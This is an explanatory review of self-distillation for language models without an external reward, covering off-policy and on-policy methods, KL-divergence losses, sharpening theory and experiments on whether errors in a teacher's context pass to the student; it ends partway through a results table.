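# Self-distillation without an external reward: how a language model's own errors carry over when it is its own teacher

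## What is self-distillation, and what does it mean to have no external reward?

Self-distillation trains a language model on targets that a copy of the same model produces. The copy is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. Usually the teacher receives some extra text, such as a worked solution, a document or an error message, and training pushes the student to respond as if it had received that text too. The method appeals to developers because it needs no stronger model and, in many versions, no program or person to score the results. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of work up to August 2026, Robert and Qader (2026) put the number of works on the method's main current form at more than two hundred.

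Using a model as its own teacher without an external reward takes fewer resources, but it also creates a risk. A teacher built from the student's weights has the student's misconceptions, and if nothing outside the model is used to check the output, no step in the procedure distinguishes a true statement from a fluent false one.

### Next-token probabilities, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" will get most of the probability because of patterns in the training text; the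 network has no separate record of which continuations are true.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make each token of the response more probable after the tokens before it. Only one token counts as correct at each position, so even a synonym counts as wrong.

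Distillation trains a student model on targets from a second model, the teacher. The student can fine-tune on text the teacher has generated, or it can learn to match all of the teacher's next-token probabilities, which contain more information because they also rank the alternatives. Traditionally the teacher is the bigger model. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), for example, used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. In self-distillation the teacher is the same size as the student but usually has more information, so Robert and Qader describe it as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

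### One prompt, two procedures

For example, the trainers may have both the prompt "What is 3 × 4?" and its solution, "12". The solution is privileged context, meaning text that the teacher receives during training but the student never does.

In off-policy self-distillation the teacher writes and the student copies.

1. The trainers give the teacher the question and the solution, with an instruction to use the solution as a guide and write its own response.
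2. The teacher writes, for instance, "Three groups of four make twelve, so the answer is 12."
3. The trainers remove the solution from the prompt and fine-tune the student to produce the teacher's sentence, word for word, from the bare question.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, followed this recipe with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They wanted to teach the model a new task in its own phrasing, so that training would disturb its other abilities less. For mathematics problems, they used a script to compare the final answer in the teacher's version with the reference answer. If the two differed, they trained on the original response instead. The script doesn't check the reasoning before the final answer, which the student also learns to reproduce.

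In on-policy self-distillation the student writes and the teacher supplies a target for each token.

1. The student receives only the question and generates a complete response, or rollout. Say it writes "3 × 4 = 7".
2. The trainers run the teacher over that same response. Its prompt contains the question, the solution "12" and an instruction to solve the problem afresh. The teacher generates no text. At each position it only outputs probabilities for the next token, given what the student had written up to there.
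3. The procedure compares the two sets of probabilities at every position and moves the student's towards the teacher's.

As an invented example of the last step, suppose that after "3 × 4 =" the student gives "12" a probability of 0.60, "7" a probability of 0.30 and all other tokens combined 0.10, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. In the version that Robert and Qader work through, the slope of the loss with respect to each token's logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. The difference is −0.35 for "12", so training raises its logit, and +0.29 for "7", so training lowers its logit. Every token in the vocabulary (about 150,000 in the Qwen3 models) gets such a correction at every position, whereas a reward is often one number for the whole response.

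The subtraction does not test whether the arithmetic is correct. If a misprint in the solution had led the teacher to favour "13", the same step would have raised the probability of "13".

On-policy training is meant to correct a mismatch between off-policy training and use. A student trained only on its teacher's text is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, but it has to do so in use. Researchers call this problem exposure bias.

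### Where the methods come from

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in its modern form in 2015. In 2018, Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained "born-again networks", in which the student has the same size and design as its teacher. Charlie Snell and colleagues described context distillation in 2022, where a language model answers with extra context and is then fine-tuned on those answers without it. The method of Yang and colleagues belongs to this off-policy line. Agarwal and colleagues had meanwhile developed the on-policy form with a larger teacher, and in January 2026 three groups independently replaced that teacher with the model itself. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher reference solutions to mathematics problems and named the method OPSD. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation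 Enables Continual Learning*, gave it expert demonstrations for tasks without a reward function. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gave it feedback on the student's attempt, such as the error message from a crashed program, and named their method SDPO. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly in this way, using a judge that spots common bugs and inserts a hint that only the teacher sees.

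Some acronyms in this literature are ambiguous, so authors' names are safer labels. Yang and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both call their method SDFT, although one is off-policy and the other on-policy. "OPSD" sometimes means the method of Zhao and colleagues and sometimes the whole on-policy family.

### The loss

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a general loss for the on-policy methods. In slightly simplified notation it is

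L(θ) = E [ Σₜ D( sg[ q(· | x, c, hₜ) ] ‖ p(· | x, hₜ) ) ]

where

- θ stands for the student's weights, which training adjusts to make L smaller;
- x is the prompt and c is the privileged context;
- hₜ is the part of the student's rollout that comes before position t;
- p is the student's probability distribution over the next token, and q is the teacher's;
- D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are;
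- Σₜ adds up the divergences over all positions in the rollout (Zhao and colleagues then divide by its length);
- E takes the average over prompts, contexts and rollouts that the student generates;
- sg is the stop-gradient, an instruction to treat whatever is inside it as a constant.

The stop-gradient matters because teacher and student may be the same network. Without it, training might also move the teacher towards the student, so that the teacher ignores its extra context. Hübotter and colleagues give this as their reason for including it. Agarwal and colleagues also treat the student's sampled text as fixed, so the loss does not credit an early token for its effect on later text.

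The stop-gradient fixes the target within a single update, but the teacher's weights may still change between updates. Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher's weights at their starting values (a frozen teacher) because they found training more stable that way. Shenfeld and colleagues let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's (a moving-average teacher).

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Summing over every token v in the vocabulary, the two directions are:

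- forward KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )
- reverse KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Forward KL weights the difference between teacher and student on each token by the teacher's probability, so it is most sensitive to tokens that the teacher gives high probability and the student gives low probability. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. With the invented numbers above, and "everything else" treated as one token, forward KL is 0.37 and reverse KL is 0.84. Most of the difference between the two values comes from the 0.30 that the student placed on "7".

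Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum if the student can match the teacher exactly, but different minima if it can't. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two humps and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL, the student spreads out to cover both humps and puts a good deal of probability between them, where the teacher has little. Under reverse KL, it concentrates near one hump and misses the other. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the spreading can cause hallucination and that concentrating near one hump reduces diversity.

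Lambert's lecture pairs off-policy training with forward KL and on-policy training with reverse KL. The first pairing follows almost directly from the definitions. Fine-tuning on teacher-written text minimises the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which equals the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are), and the student can't affect that entropy. The second pairing is more of a convention, because either direction can be computed on the student's text once probabilities for the full vocabulary are available at each position. Zhao and colleagues got better results with forward KL. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with forward KL rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, then fell to 41.1% after 100. With reverse KL it reached 37.5% and then fell to 35.0%. This is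 one small model on a thirty-question exam, though each figure averages twelve attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but also found forward KL better in practice. Hübotter and colleagues wrote their loss with reverse KL but adopted a symmetric blend of the two for stability.

### What "no external reward" leaves in

In reinforcement learning for mathematics or code, a checker outside the model compares the final answer with a key, or runs the program against tests, and returns a score. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several responses to a problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO with eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. Their own method uses a single response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem and does not score it.

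It is in this sense that *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the approach as supervision "without external rewards". The teacher in that description nevertheless has a reference answer or solution in its prompt. Someone wrote that solution, and it bears directly on whether the student's answer is true. Information from outside the model has reached the student; it has simply come in as text and not as a number. The absence of a reward is therefore a different thing from the absence of grounding, meaning any outside information that bears on the truth of the output. Methods that go by the name of self-distillation sit at several degrees of it:

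- Nothing at all: the teacher receives the same text as the student. The distillation term of Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, is of this kind. Its teacher is a frozen earlier snapshot of the model with no added context, although a second term in their loss trains on questions with correct answers.
- Context that the model made itself: for example, one of its own earlier attempts at the problem.
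- Unverified outside text: a document or answer from elsewhere that nobody has checked. One of the datasets of Yang and colleagues, Alpaca, consists of responses that another language model generated.
- Verified solutions: the reference solutions of Zhao and colleagues.
- Environment feedback: what comes back when the student's output meets a compiler, a test suite or a judge. Hübotter and colleagues show a runtime error that names the failing line and the last input.
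- A reward: a score for the student's output.

The list is not a strict ranking. A full worked solution contains far more information than a pass or a fail, but it is about the problem and exists before the student writes anything, whereas feedback and rewards are about what the student wrote. When a student trains against a teacher that reads the solution, it can produce a wrong answer that no part of the training loop identifies as wrong, because the loop only measures the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities.

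Many methods also combine several degrees of grounding. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a teacher whose context is typically one of the student's own unverified attempts, but the procedure uses an answer key to choose which text the student learns from. It first checks the final answers of several rollouts, then trains only on the shortest one that passes. Yang and colleagues use an answer check in a similar way. When only a pass-or-fail score is available, Hübotter and colleagues turn the reward into context by placing a successful attempt in the teacher's prompt for a failed one.

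Even when the prompt contains a verified solution, the student may learn something other than its content. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) replaced the solution to the problem with a worked solution to a different problem. It concluded that the training signal does more than transfer the answer, because the presence of a solution also changes how the teacher behaves, and that this change may be an important part of what the student learns.

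Shenfeld and colleagues show that self-distillation without an external reward still has an internal one. They prove that minimising reverse KL is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. In the multiplication example, the token "12" gets a reward of +0.46 and "7" gets −3.4. This reward measures agreement with a better-informed copy of the model, so it tracks the truth only as far as the copy does. They call the premise that the copy does track the truth the in-context assumption, and they tested it on a tool-use benchmark. The base model solved 42% of the tasks alone and 100% with the appropriate demonstration in its prompt, and the reasoning was valid in all 50 of the teacher's responses that they read. These results are good evidence that the assumption holds when the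 teacher has an expert demonstration for every prompt, but they do not extend to teachers that work from unchecked text or from their own earlier output.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat them as a special case of error. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also mention the common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Most experiments on the 2026 methods grade final answers to mathematics problems, so they count errors of every kind without separating out invented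 facts.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. It treats factual correctness as a separate matter that requires "an oracle external to the model". In its example, a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is wrong but agrees with the training data, so it does not count as a hallucination. By the same rule, a student that inherits a falsehood supported by the training data does not hallucinate either, so the definition is poorly suited to studying inherited error.

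Kaplan and colleagues use the narrowest definition of hallucination, which is an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They measure it on facts that the original model got right under every variation of the prompt they tried. A student that forgot nothing but repeated every error it started with would have a hallucination rate of zero. Their finding that self-distillation reduces hallucination therefore means that it reduces forgetting, but doesn't show what happens to errors the model already made before fine-tuning.

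## What can a model learn from a copy that knows nothing more than it does?

If the teacher has the same weights as the student and reads the same prompt, it outputs the same probabilities. The KL divergence is then zero in both directions, because every term contains the logarithm of a ratio that equals one, and the correction to each token's logit is also zero. This holds at every position of every rollout, whether or not the text so far is true. If the student gives the wrong product "7" a probability of 0.30, so does the teacher, and training leaves it at 0.30.

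### Fine-tuning on raw samples

In the off-policy version the model writes responses and fine-tuning makes them more probable. Individual updates do change the weights, but on average the changes cancel. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, give the proof in one line. For tokens v drawn from the model's own distribution p,

E[ ∇ log p(v) ] = Σᵥ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σᵥ ∇p(v) = ∇ Σᵥ p(v) = ∇1 = 0

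where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

For example, suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the false one a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.4. Each sample of the false answer raises its logit in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and this happens six times in ten. Each sample of the true answer lowers the false answer's logit in proportion to 0.6, and this happens four times in ten, so the two effects cancel on average. But a real batch rarely has these exact proportions. If seven of ten samples are false, training moves the model towards the false answer, and the next batch may move it back. The model moves only because of this sampling noise, which doesn't depend on which answer is true.

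The cancellation is exact at the start of training if responses are sampled at a temperature of 1 and the loss sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Many training programs divide that sum by the number of tokens in the batch. *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that this division can leave a slight bias towards shorter responses, whether they are true or false.

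### What breaks the symmetry

To move the model in a consistent direction, developers have to make the training targets differ from its current output. Five common ways of doing so are:

- A lower sampling temperature. Temperature is a setting T that raises every probability to the power 1/T before the software rescales them to sum to one. Below 1, it makes likely tokens likelier still. It adds no information about the world.
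- Truncated sampling. The software discards unlikely tokens before it draws one. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This also only reshapes what the model already had.
- Filtering. A filter that uses the model's own probabilities, or a majority vote among its answers, adds nothing from outside. A filter that runs the program or consults an answer key does. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), which compared filters for self-distillation on code, only a strict filter that launched the program gave a gain over the control. A lenient filter on whether the program built merely matched it.
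- Extra context. A document or solution from elsewhere can add information. A rationale that the model wrote itself can't, although it may change which answer the teacher favours.
- Older weights. A teacher with earlier weights can restore something that training has since erased, but it can't supply a fact that the model never had. At the first step it is identical to the student, so it has no effect until something else moves the student. The frozen snapshot of Kaplan and colleagues has this role, and their second loss term does the moving.

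### Sharpening, with the false answer ahead and behind

Lowering the sampling temperature favors whichever answer starts out more probable, even if it is false. Suppose that, on the same question, the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.4. Sampling the training data at temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the false answer's probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. If the student learns these proportions exactly and becomes the teacher for the next round, that probability rises to 0.84 in the second round and 0.96 in the third.

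If the true answer starts at 0.6 instead, the same three rounds take it to 0.96. Nothing in the procedure depends on which answer is true. Li and colleagues show that the temperatures of successive rounds multiply when the fitting is exact, so three rounds at 0.5 give the same distribution as sampling once from the original model at 0.125.

A model that is wrong most of the time can still improve by sharpening if its errors are spread out enough that the true answer is more likely than any single false one. For example, if the true answer has probability 0.4 and three different false answers have 0.2 each, one round at temperature 0.5 raises the true answer's probability to 0.57, and three rounds raise it to 0.99.

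A model's average score can rise even as some of its wrong answers become more likely. In a hypothetical test of 100 two-answer questions, the model initially gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30. Three rounds of self-distillation raise its expected accuracy from 54% to about 68%, but they also raise the probability of the false answer on those 30 questions from 0.6 to 0.96.

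### The sharpening account of self-improvement

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) built a general theory around this effect in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They start with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training can't create information the model lacked. Self-training can, however, make information the model already has easier to extract. Calculating the model's probability for a given response is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

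Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely complete response. Suppose a model starts its response with "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", it divides its probability equally among four endings, and after "B", it gives one ending a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and produces a response with a probability of 0.15, although the most likely response starts with "B" and has a probability of 0.36.

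Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with a high self-reward, a score calculated from the model alone. Their main self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response. One of their algorithms draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes the model on it. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to y\*, the original model's most likely response. The number of samples needed depends on the average of 1/π(y\*|x), where π(y\*|x) is the original model's probability of giving y\* in response to prompt x. If that probability is one in a hundred, the algorithm needs about a hundred samples to find y\*. A variant that actively explores the possible responses can sometimes use fewer samples.

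These theorems are about reaching the most likely response, and only experiments can check whether that response is also a good one. Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 responses per question from several models on mathematics, logic and science questions. In every combination of model and task, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned on the most likely of 50 responses, using four combinations that had looked promising. Relative to greedy decoding, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH benchmark but by only 2% for the same model on the easier GSM8K.

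Selecting by likelihood lowered accuracy in some other cases. Sometimes the model did so poorly on a task that its probabilities were a bad guide to correctness. In other cases, the procedure favoured short responses, which tend to be likelier because fewer probabilities are multiplied together, and so it lost the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that another self-reward, agreement among a model's own answers, can also fail because it can end up favouring confidently wrong ones.

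The evidence for the condition comes from reasoning problems and multiple-choice questions, so we can conclude little from it about factual claims in long text. If the training text repeats a misconception more often than its correction, the model may well give the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and sharpening will then reinforce the false answer.

### Repeated self-distillation as regularisation

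Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied repeated rounds in a simpler setting. A model fits a smooth function to labelled data points, with a small tolerance for squared error. Its predictions then replace the labels, a new model fits those, and so on. The labels can be written as a sum of components, and each round multiplies component k by

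dₖ / (c + dₖ)

where dₖ is a positive number that is larger for patterns the smoothness requirement penalises less, and c is a positive number that depends on the error tolerance and changes from round to round. The factor is always below one, so every component shrinks, and those with small dₖ shrink fastest. If c stayed at 1, a component with dₖ = 9 would keep 73% of its size after three rounds, while one with dₖ = 1 would keep 12.5%.

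The function therefore gets simpler with each round. This reduces overfitting at first if the fastest-shrinking components are mostly noise. Later rounds remove real detail, and eventually the function collapses to zero. Mobahi and colleagues saw test accuracy rise and then fall in this way when they repeatedly self-distilled image classifiers. If the model fits its labels exactly, every round reproduces the same model, which is the counterpart of the zero KL between identical copies.

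The result is only a loose guide to language models. It concerns regression on a fixed set of inputs, where the first labels came from outside the model and each round trains a new model. It extends to neural networks only through an approximation that applies to very wide ones. A language model that trains on its own samples also generates the text it learns from, and sharpening pushes its probabilities towards a single answer rather than shrinking its outputs towards zero. The theory gives a reason to expect early gains and later losses, but it can't predict how many rounds a language model can go through before it gets worse.

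### Gains from unchecked responses

Li and colleagues used mathematics problems to test a method with no reward and no filter. In each round, the current model writes one response per problem, fine-tuning makes every response more probable whether or not its answer is correct, and the updated model writes the next batch. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampling temperature rose from 0.6 to 1 over the first two passes through the problems and stayed at 1 for the third pass. They compared the trained model with the original model at its best decoding temperature.

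Over six benchmarks, pass@1 (the average accuracy of a single attempt) rose from 22.7% to 39.5%, and pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) rose from 61.0% to 67.9%. The results were much weaker for most other models. Eight of nine starting models improved on an average of pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32, but the confidence interval for the gain excluded zero for only two, both from the Qwen2.5 family. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.0 points on pass@1 and lost 2.6 on pass@32, as expected when a model concentrates on fewer answers. GRPO, which used an answer key, scored higher on the same training problems with all three models compared.

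The temperature schedule affected the scores, as expected from the zero-gradient argument. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average score of 44.6 when training samples were drawn at temperature 1 throughout, compared with 55.0 with the cold start. The untrained model scored 43.7 at its best temperature but only 38.2 at temperature 1, the setting used to evaluate the trained models. Training without the cold start therefore still raised the score at temperature 1 by about six points. Li and colleagues do not isolate the cause of this gain, but the length-averaged loss is one possibility.

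Cooling alone can't explain the full gain, because the untrained model was already using its best decoding temperature. Li and colleagues point to shared weights. The same weights produce the probabilities for every prompt, so an update on one problem also changes the output on others. They illustrate this with a two-parameter model trained on one input and tested on another. Its probability of the correct choice on the second input rises from 0.475 to 0.587, although no decoding temperature could have taken the original model above 0.5. If the other choice is the correct one, the same update lowers its probability from 0.525 to 0.413. In the language model itself, training changed the most likely next token at 7 of 240 tested positions, which a change of temperature can't do.

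Part of the gain also comes from finishing the response in the right format. At temperature 0.3, a script could extract a final answer from 81% of the original model's responses and 95% of the trained model's. Accuracy across all responses rose from 37% to 49%, but among those with an extractable answer, it rose only from about 46% to 52%.

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, found that unchecked samples can improve programming too. They took about 10,000 competition problems, sampled one solution to each from the model, removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6 (131 problems). On the hard problems, its pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model did not lose diversity. All six models they tried improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. Without this fine-tuning,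 changing the decoding temperature of Qwen3-30B-Instruct only moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%.

For this model they sampled at temperature 1.6, which evens out the probabilities, whereas the worked example used cooling. They also kept at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which removes the unlikely ones. They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right and the rest are distractors. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens lead to workable solutions. Truncation removes the distractors at locks, while the high temperature keeps several options open at forks.

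Small changes at locks can add up to a large effect on the whole program. If a program has 100 locks and the model has a 1% chance of a slip at each, it avoids a slip at all of them 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of a slip to 0.1% raises that to 90%, with no new knowledge of programming.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gain came from correct samples by raising the temperature to 2.0 and removing the truncation. About 62% of the resulting samples contained no extractable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on these samples still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, as long as the researchers used truncation when testing the trained model. This is strong evidence that the improvement did not come mainly from correct samples.

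The reshaping had side effects in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME because it often wrote a block of code instead of a numerical answer. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within 0.3 points of their original scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as one would expect if the training added no facts.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, report a large gain of 10.2 points on MMLU with Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model. Their method gives the model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes its own questions, rationales and answers. The teacher sees the rationale and answer, while the student sees only the question. The procedure drops any question for which the student's answer already matches the model's proposed answer on every attempt, because the teacher's probabilities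 would then be almost the same as the student's. Since the method uses no outside documents or answer key, the gain must come from better use of what the weights already contained, or from better handling of the test format. A higher score on a knowledge test therefore does not prove that a model has acquired new facts.

Training can also reinforce a model's errors while improving its scores. Li and colleagues took correct responses to 128 mathematics problems, changed one digit in each final answer and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the result for two updates. The model then gave the wrong answers higher probability. It also became better at predicting the reasoning in correct solutions to problems outside the training set, almost exactly as much as when it trained on the unaltered responses. The test measured probabilities, not accuracy. Because the errors were planted, it also does not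 show what happens to misconceptions a model already has.

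## When the teacher says something false, does the student learn it?

When Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on solutions with one altered digit, the wrong answers became more probable. Their student was trained to copy the text word for word. In on-policy training, a false statement in the teacher's prompt affects the student directly only if it raises the teacher's probability for false tokens, and only at positions the student reaches in its own writing. Wrong context has done little damage in experiments on mathematics problems, but there is less reason to expect the same for factual prose.

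### The push on a single false token

Suppose the teacher's material gives Ada Lovelace's birth year as 1816, when the true year is 1815. After the words "Ada Lovelace was born in", the student gives "1815" a probability of 0.70 and "1816" a probability of 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token.)

In off-policy training, the teacher writes a biography containing "1816" and the student is trained to reproduce it. If the student gave "1816" a probability of 0.05 and "1815" a probability of 0.70, fine-tuning raises the logit of "1816" in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and lowers the logit of "1815" in proportion to 0.70. The same happens at every false word in the text, and the increase is largest for the words to which the student gave the lowest probability.

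In on-policy training, the push on a token depends on the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, as in the multiplication example. If the teacher has the false text in its context but still gives "1815" 0.60 and "1816" only 0.20, the push is −0.10 on "1815" and +0.15 on "1816". If the teacher follows the text almost completely and gives "1816" 0.95, the push on "1816" is +0.90, nearly as strong as in copying. If the student's response never reaches the birth year, neither token receives a direct push.

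A student trained on one sampled response can't tell how uncertain its teacher was. If the teacher gives the wrong year, "1816", a probability of 0.40, about four in ten of its biographies will state it. A student trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities would learn the 0.40 instead. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, make this point about the standard practice of training on one sampled response per prompt. They find that this practice makes each student's answers less varied than they should be, while students trained separately still differ from one another. They also prove, for linear regression, that averaging k teacher responses reduces the noise in proportion to 1/k.

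### The argument that flawed context loses its flaws

Sick and colleagues, whose model writes its own questions, rationales and answers, argue that on-policy training filters out errors in the teacher's context. The teacher adjusts the model's existing probabilities according to how well each continuation fits the context, so an error changes the target only to the extent that it is plausible under the model.

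The argument can be written as

q(v) ∝ p(v) · w(v)

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and w(v) measures how well v fits the context. Suppose the false text makes "1816" fit ten times better than any other year. A student that started at 0.05 then gets a target of about 0.34. For an absurd year that started at 0.0001, the same factor gives a target of only 0.001. But a student that already half believed the error, at 0.30, gets a target of 0.81.

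The filter is therefore weakest against errors that are already plausible under the model, and Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The filter's strength also depends on how the teacher uses its prompt. A language model can copy a name or number straight from the prompt, which amounts to a very large w(v), so its prior probabilities then offer little protection.

Sick and colleagues tested the argument on Gemma 4 E2B. They switched off their quality filters, replaced a fraction of the model's proposed answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy on MMLU, where the model scored 37.5% before this training.

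| Share of answers replaced | Copying | On-policy, answer as context |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 75% | 33.1 | 40.8 |

The student trained by copying ended below the untrained model, while the on-policy student lost only 1.9 points. But on-policy training with no extra context reached 40.6% in a separate test with the filters on, so a student whose teacher saw mostly wrong answers did about as well as one whose teacher saw no extra context. The wrong answers removed most of the benefit of the context but did little other harm.

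Several features of the set-up may have helped. The description mentions replacing the answers but not the rationales, and in another test the rationale alone produced a gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model. The teacher's prompt calls the material a "potential reference solution", which implies that it could be wrong. Sick and colleagues also use a blended divergence that can't exceed about 0.5 at any position, so a token on which teacher and student disagree strongly can't dominate an update. They acknowledge that errors the model makes consistently still enter training, because their filters check the model only against itself.

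### Incorrect solutions from a stronger model

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. It tests whether the worked solution in the teacher's prompt has to reach the right answer. The students were Qwen3-4B for text problems and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct for problems with images. A larger expert model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote three solutions to each training problem. A language model then compared each final answer with the reference answer.

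The researchers kept only problems for which the expert had produced at least one correct and one incorrect solution, so every version of the training used the same problems. In the on-policy version, the teacher read the expert's solution. In the copying version, the student learned to reproduce it. Changes in accuracy, in percentage points and averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | Expert's solution | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks | Image problems only the expert solved |
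|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Correct | +1.95 | +3.69 | +11.8 |
| On-policy | Incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 | +11.1 |
| Copying | Correct | −5.65 | +2.06 | +5.3 |
| Copying | Incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 | +2.1 |

The last column covers 3,044 test problems that the expert solved and the untrained student did not, in one attempt each. When the untrained student tried these problems again, it succeeded 26.6% of the time. On-policy training raised this by 11.8 points when the teacher was given correct solutions and by 11.1 when it was given incorrect ones. Radevski and colleagues consider that difference within noise. Copying incorrect solutions gave less than half the gain of copying correct ones. They conclude that the student learns the errors when it copies an incorrect solution, but not when only the teacher sees the solution.

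The image results support that conclusion better than the text results do. On text, copying correct solutions lowered accuracy by 5.65 points, while copying incorrect ones raised it slightly, so something other than correctness, which Radevski and colleagues call a confound, must have caused the outcome. The two on-policy students both gained 1.95 points on average, but this match is partly a coincidence, since their results differ on each of the three competitions averaged. With correct solutions, the score on the 2025 AIME fell by 0.56 points and the score on HMMT, another mathematics competition, rose by 1.95. With incorrect solutions, the AIME score rose by 1.39 points and the HMMT score fell by 0.55.

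If the student inherited the expert's errors, this would be most visible on the 906 image problems that the student had solved before training and the expert had not. On-policy training lowered the student's accuracy on these problems by 1.5 points with correct solutions and by 3.1 points with incorrect ones. The group is small, so the difference may be noise.

They also tried the student model's own solutions. Its correct solutions, used as on-policy context, raised accuracy by 0.83 points on text and 1.02 on images, well below the gains from the expert's solutions. When the student was trained to copy its own solutions, correctness made little difference. Accuracy on images rose by 1.19 points with correct solutions and 1.25 with incorrect ones, possibly because a model already gives its own text high probability, so copying it produces only small updates. The results do not include on-policy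 training with the model's own incorrect solutions as context, which would have been the closest test of a model teaching itself from its own mistakes.

### What the incorrect solutions changed in the training signal

To explain why incorrect solutions had a small effect, Radevski and colleagues measured the update for each token directly. They took one response from the untrained student for each of 500 training problems, then computed the teacher's probabilities for those responses with different texts in its prompt. For each text, they compared the update with the one a correct solution gives, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Larger updates counted for more in the average.

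| Text in the teacher's prompt | Image problems | Text problems |
|---|---|---|
| A second correct solution | 0.77 | 0.89 |
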